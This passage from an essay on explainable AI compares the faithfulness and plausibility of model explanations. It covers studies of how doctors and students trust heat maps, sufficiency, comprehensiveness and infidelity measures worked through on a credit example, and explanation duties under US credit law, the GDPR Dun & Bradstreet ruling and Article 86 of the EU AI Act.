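The researchers designed these surrogates to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But a developer with several surrogates of similar fidelity might choose the most sensible-looking one in good faith, with the same effect. Letting people ask questions may help. When six other students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

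Developers can also raise plausibility directly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, define it more narrowly, as agreement with what people have marked as relevant. They trained networks to recognise items of clothing in pictures that contained misleading clues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Some training methods rewarded heat maps that fell on the clothing. On average, these methods moved up to 14 percentage points more of the maps' weight onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the clue no longer matched the class. Measures of faithfulness didn't reliably improve either. A heat map in the right place is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the part of the picture it highlights, especially if training rewarded such maps.

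### Doctors, students and butterflies

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that experts are better at recognizing a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The researchers showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students heat maps on chest X-rays and pictures of butterflies. Each map highlighted either the feature an expert would use or something irrelevant, and came with a very low or very high faithfulness score. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend the model, from −2 to 2.

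On the X-rays, a map in the medically relevant place raised the doctors' ratings by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A high score raised ratings by 0.82 points over a low one when the map was in the right place and by 0.11 when it wasn't, but neither increase was statistically significant. So the doctors gave a model credit for agreeing with them even when a low score indicated that the map didn't describe the model.

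Students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones also trusted models whose maps matched what they had learned, so this trust didn't require medical training.

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons that tested it was statistically significant, and participants were given a faithfulness score, which people seldom have in practice. The laypeople in the X-ray part of the study were also computer science students, who may take such a score more seriously than a bank customer would.

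### An expert with hours and a customer with a minute

Short explanations seem to help people predict a model if the explanations are also faithful. The two-feature formula was both short and faithful, and it worked better than the eight-feature one. There is less reason to expect short explanations to help people catch errors. In the apartment experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model, but a warning about the unusual apartment did. To catch an error, a reader needs some idea of the right answer and a reason to look for a wrong one, and a description of the model doesn't provide either.

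Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list in which every item is correct, because a year spent raising an income that the model ignores would be wasted. The scientist may be willing to read much more and may accept some false leads, which expert knowledge can weed out, but doesn't want to miss a discovery.

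A customer with only a minute is therefore better served by an explanation that covers fewer cases but stays true, such as the bank's statement about existing customers. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people trying to understand a whole program learned more from complete but simplified explanations than from truthful but partial ones. That finding doesn't necessarily apply to an applicant, who usually wants to know about one decision.

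An expert with hours can use a longer explanation, preferably layered, with details on request. The expert should record an independent judgement before seeing the model's prediction, and should test whether the explanation is faithful separately from whether it looks right. These recommendations are extrapolations. None of the experiments by Kulesza, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Baer or their colleagues gave the same explanation to some people for a minute and to others for an hour, so we can't yet tell from them how much longer an explanation should be when the reader has more time.

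## Which test of faithfulness applies when a decision must be explained

A customer with only a minute needs a short explanation, and the law often entitles people to one when a model has contributed to a decision against them. Someone then has to check that the explanation is faithful. Researchers have several standard measures of faithfulness, but these can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

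### Three measures

An explanation of a single decision often cites a few features, or gives each feature a number for its contribution. To test it, someone changes the input and records what happens to the model's score. Let s(x) be the score for input x, where a higher score means stronger support for the decision in question. Two common measures apply to explanations that cite features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the cited features kept)

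comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the cited features removed).

An explanation does well if its sufficiency score is low, which means the cited features are enough to keep the model's score up, and its comprehensiveness score is high, which means the model's score depends on those features. DeYoung and colleagues devised both measures for text, where removing a feature means deleting a word. In tabular data, the tester has to replace the feature with a reference value.

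Infidelity applies to explanations that state contributions:

infidelity = the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over the chosen changes I.

Here φ is the list of contributions and I is the list of amounts that the tester subtracts from the features. The product φ · I is the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was right.

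Suppose that a bank's credit score starts at 0.5. High income adds 0.4, and an uncorrected late payment subtracts 0.7. With yes as 1 and no as 0,

s = 0.5 + 0.4 × income − 0.7 × late payment × (1 − correction).

One applicant has a high income and a late payment that the bank has since corrected, so the score is 0.9. The reference values are those of an applicant with no high income, late payment or correction.

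| Feature cited | Score if only this is kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score if this is removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Income is the better explanation by sufficiency, because a high income is enough for a score of 0.9 when there is no late payment. The correction is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because this applicant does have a late payment and would score only 0.2 without the correction.

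Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on which changes the tester chooses. If the tester changes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0.4 for income, 0 for the late payment and 0.7 for the correction. An explanation that states those contributions has an infidelity of 0, while one that attributes 0.4 to income and nothing to the other features has an infidelity of 0.7² ÷ 3, or about 0.16. If the tester instead treats the late payment and its correction as a single entry and removes both together, the score doesn't change, because a corrected late payment doesn't lower it. When the tester changes only income and this entry, one at a time, the income-only explanation has an infidelity of 0, and the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.7² ÷ 2, or about 0.25.

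Treating the late payment and its correction as a single entry has some merit. Removing the late payment alone leaves a correction with nothing to correct, and no real applicant has a file like that. The sufficiency figure for the correction relies on the same impossible file.

The measures can also conflict without any such oddity. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that takes four yes-or-no features and gives a score from 0 to 20. Changing a feature from no to yes never lowers the score. One of their explanations correctly predicts the effect of changing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only the two features that this explanation ranks highest drops the score from 20 to 1. The explanation does worst of the three they compare on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

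### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in one common form. The measures differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as agreement between the explanation and the model, and how they combine the results into one figure.

How a measure combines results can matter as much as the choice of inputs. One of the eight measures uses the correlation between the predicted and actual falls in the score. Suppose an explanation doubles every contribution in the credit example, to 0.8, 0 and 1.4. If the tester changes one feature at a time, the correlation is 1, because each predicted fall is twice the actual one. But the infidelity is about 0.22, worse than for the explanation that mentioned only income. The doubling doesn't affect a reader who only wants to know which feature mattered most, but it misleads one who wants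 to know how far the score would fall.

Shanklin and colleagues think that the measures share a concept of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model's behaviour. The measures disagree because explanations usually don't specify their claim, not because some measure faithfulness badly. "Because of your high income" could mean that a high income was enough for approval, or that the bank would have refused the applicant without it. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. Choosing between them requires knowing what the explanation is for, so the choice must be justified by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

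This account seems right about the measures it covers, but they all compare only the model's scores for different inputs. The account therefore helps someone choose a test of a claim about behaviour, such as "the bank would have refused you without the correction". It can't replace tests of mechanistic faithfulness. This limit may matter little to a loan applicant, who seldom needs to know the order in which a program did its calculations.

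### Credit denial notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before they used neural networks. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and need not use any particular method to choose the reasons.

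These rules still apply, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible agency, withdrew some of its guidance on them in 2025. That guidance, issued in 2022, stated that creditors who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as other creditors. In April 2026, the Bureau issued a rule that removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither step changed the statute's requirement to give reasons or the parts of the official interpretation that require those reasons to be accurate.

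They examine a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure starts with the profile of an approved applicant and replaces one factor at a time with the refused applicant's value, recording how much each replacement raises the predicted risk. The increases depend on the order of the replacements, so the procedure averages each factor's increase over all possible orders. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages, which are called Shapley values.

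The result depends on which approved applicant serves as the reference. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several options, but their illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Suppose people who only just qualify average five years of credit history, while the strong profile has fifteen. An applicant with five years could then receive a notice that lists a short history as a reason for refusal, even though many people with the same history get loans. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the bank refused this person instead of approving them, and it should help people see where they fell short. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

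Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if the applicant changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
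| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications, even though changing either of the other factors would help more. If the bank had recorded this person's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

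A bank could instead rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the result, but this fails in the opposite case. If a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor would then score 0, and the notice might omit the penalty. Shapley values would give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes favour a reference near the threshold but don't settle how to treat interactions. A notice could name an interacting pair as one reason, which would work for both of these examples, but a model with many features has many pairs.

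### Whether a formula is an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The leading case on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

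An Austrian court had ordered the agency to explain the assessment properly, and a second court had to decide what that order required. The second court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the answer.

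The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Merely supplying a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right, nor does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how.

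The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the credit example, the bank could say "without the correction, your score would have been 0.2 instead of 0.9". This explanation is short, and the bank can verify it by running its own model. It resembles comprehensiveness more than sufficiency, because it describes what happens when a fact about the applicant changes and everything else stays the same.

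However, the customer can't easily check such a statement. This worried the Austrian court because what the agency had told her seemed to contradict the assessment it had given the phone company. The Court of Justice replied that the agency must explain any difference between the two results. It didn't adopt the expert's list or specify a test for whether an explanation describes the procedure actually used.

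### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, and it covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a bank employee makes the final decision with a model's help. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

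This right, set out in Article 86, has probably applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems on the annex's list, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply too.

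### Faithfulness and explicitness in the three rules

All three rules ask for some faithfulness and some explicitness, but in different proportions.

| Rule | Demand for faithfulness | Demand for explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | The factors must be ones the creditor scored, with no principal reason missing | A list of factors is enough, without how or why they counted |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | The procedure and principles must be those the company applied | The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a bare formula fails |
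| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |

The American rule is strict about which factors a notice names but requires very little detail about how the model used them. A notice that lists "length of credit history" can comply even if the reader can't tell how long a history would have been enough. The GDPR requires more of the model's logic, explained so that an ordinary person can follow it. Article 86 is the vaguest about faithfulness. It has no phrase like "actually applied", though an explanation that misstated the system's role could hardly be a meaningful account of it.

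None of these rules specifies a measure, but some measures fit them better than others. The American ban on leaving out a principal reason counts against relying on sufficiency alone, because a single cited factor can be enough for a refusal while other principal reasons go unmentioned. Comprehensiveness is more likely to expose the omission, because if the tester removes the cited factors and the model still refuses the applicant, something is missing from the notice.

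Rao argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error at once, and criticises the AI Act on this ground. The argument is a problem for any rule that demands a readable explanation of a whole complicated model, but it matters less for the rights described here, which concern single decisions.

### Legitimate reasons and real ones

Lawyers disagree about whether the stated reason has to be the real one. Gillian Hadfield has argued that people who ask for an explanation mainly want to know whether the decision was justifiable. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan based on a black-box model may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, even if it doesn't know what the model relied on. It could cite a low credit score or a short work record, but not race.

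Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, reject this. They compare an explanation program to a court clerk who doesn't know why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. It fits the morning's decisions and would be a respectable ground for refusal, but the judge may never have considered it, and the prisoner might spend a year earning the diploma only to be refused again.

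Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". Human judges often can't know their own motives, so it would be unreasonable to require them to report these correctly. But developers can choose a readable model, so Babic and Cohen see no excuse for accepting anything less than the real reasons from an algorithm. American credit law supports their view on this point, since Hadfield's bank would violate the official interpretation if it cited a work record that its model hadn't scored.

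They object to surrogates such as LIME, using the example of an invented law school that selects students with a neural network based on admission test score and college grades. The school explains refusals with a straight-line approximation of the network's curved boundary. The two agree closely near the average applicant. But for someone with a test score of 175, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough according to the line, while the network requires 3.4. A student who relied on the line might apply again with 3.2 and be refused again.

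LIME would fit a new line for each student, which should reduce this error. Babic and Cohen reply that the explanations then contradict one another. The line that explains why the school refused one student may imply that it should have admitted another student whom it also refused. Students who compare their explanations will then see that neither line is the school's rule.

Giving people different reasons isn't necessarily insincere. A small decision tree also gives different reasons to people on different branches, and all of them can be true. The lines are a problem because the school doesn't say where each one stops holding. The objection is also much weaker against the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested. If the school runs its network with different grades and tells the student "with a 3.4, we would have admitted you", it hasn't used a surrogate. The statement is true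 of the network, though it may stop being true if the school retrains the network.

Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen would start from a presumption in favour of readable models, but a developer could overcome it with evidence that a black box is more suitable. For some decisions, such as allocating organs for transplant or sentencing criminals, they think a readable model may be the right choice even if it is less accurate.

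### True reasons from a secret model

Many companies have a commercial reason to avoid readable models. If a lender's model is a short list of rules and every refusal reveals one of them, a competitor can submit fake applications and soon reconstruct the list. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose a way to give each applicant a faithful reason while revealing as little of the model as possible.

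Their method, Faithful Defense, works on models that refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Suppose that one rule is "income below 5,000". The lender doesn't tell a 19-year-old applicant the whole rule. It says "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits this description would indeed get a refusal, but a competitor doesn't learn that the lender also refuses older people on that income. In general, an explanation e counts as faithful if it contains every condition of some rule r that the applicant meets:

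r ⊆ e.

The program starts with such a rule and adds conditions that are true of the applicant, up to a fixed number. It chooses the conditions that leave the fewest people in the training data fitting the description. If an earlier explanation also covers a new applicant, the lender repeats it, which reveals nothing more about the model. In tests with three strategies for copying a model and six ways of explaining it, the researchers found the method effective at protecting the model.

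This is a stronger guarantee than LIME can give. If the lender states the conditions, everyone who meets them will get the same decision, so the relevance error that Koriche and colleagues measured is zero. But the added conditions are a serious weakness, because the applicant will naturally read "age 20 or under" as part of the reason even though the lender's rule doesn't use age. Zhong and colleagues defend the added conditions by pointing out that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20 without changing any decision. The explanation would then match one of the model's rules exactly.

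Under that defence, two models have the same logic if they give the same outputs, so the lender could add any recorded fact about the applicant to the reason. Two of the three versions of the method do something similar, adding random conditions when there is still room. If income is the only ground for refusal, "income" and "income and age" get the same perfect results on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so neither test would detect the problem. Changing one feature at a time would detect it, because raising the applicant's age to 30 would not change the decision. An American lender that listed age as a principal reason would also have trouble claiming that the notice named only factors it had scored.

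The method also gives only one reason, even when there are several. If the lender has another rule against unemployed applicants, and this applicant is unemployed, the explanation may still mention only income and age. It would then have perfect sufficiency, since those facts alone lead to a refusal, but zero comprehensiveness, since the lender would refuse the applicant even without them. Zhong and colleagues would add a warning that there may be other reasons. The warning keeps the explanation from being misleading, but someone who finds a better-paid job might still want to know what else to fix, and a US notice must not leave out a principal reason.

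The Court of Justice ruled that a company that regards part of an explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access. A lender could therefore keep its full list of rules from competitors and still give the applicant a short reason without invented conditions. The authority could check that reason against the full list, which the applicant can't do.
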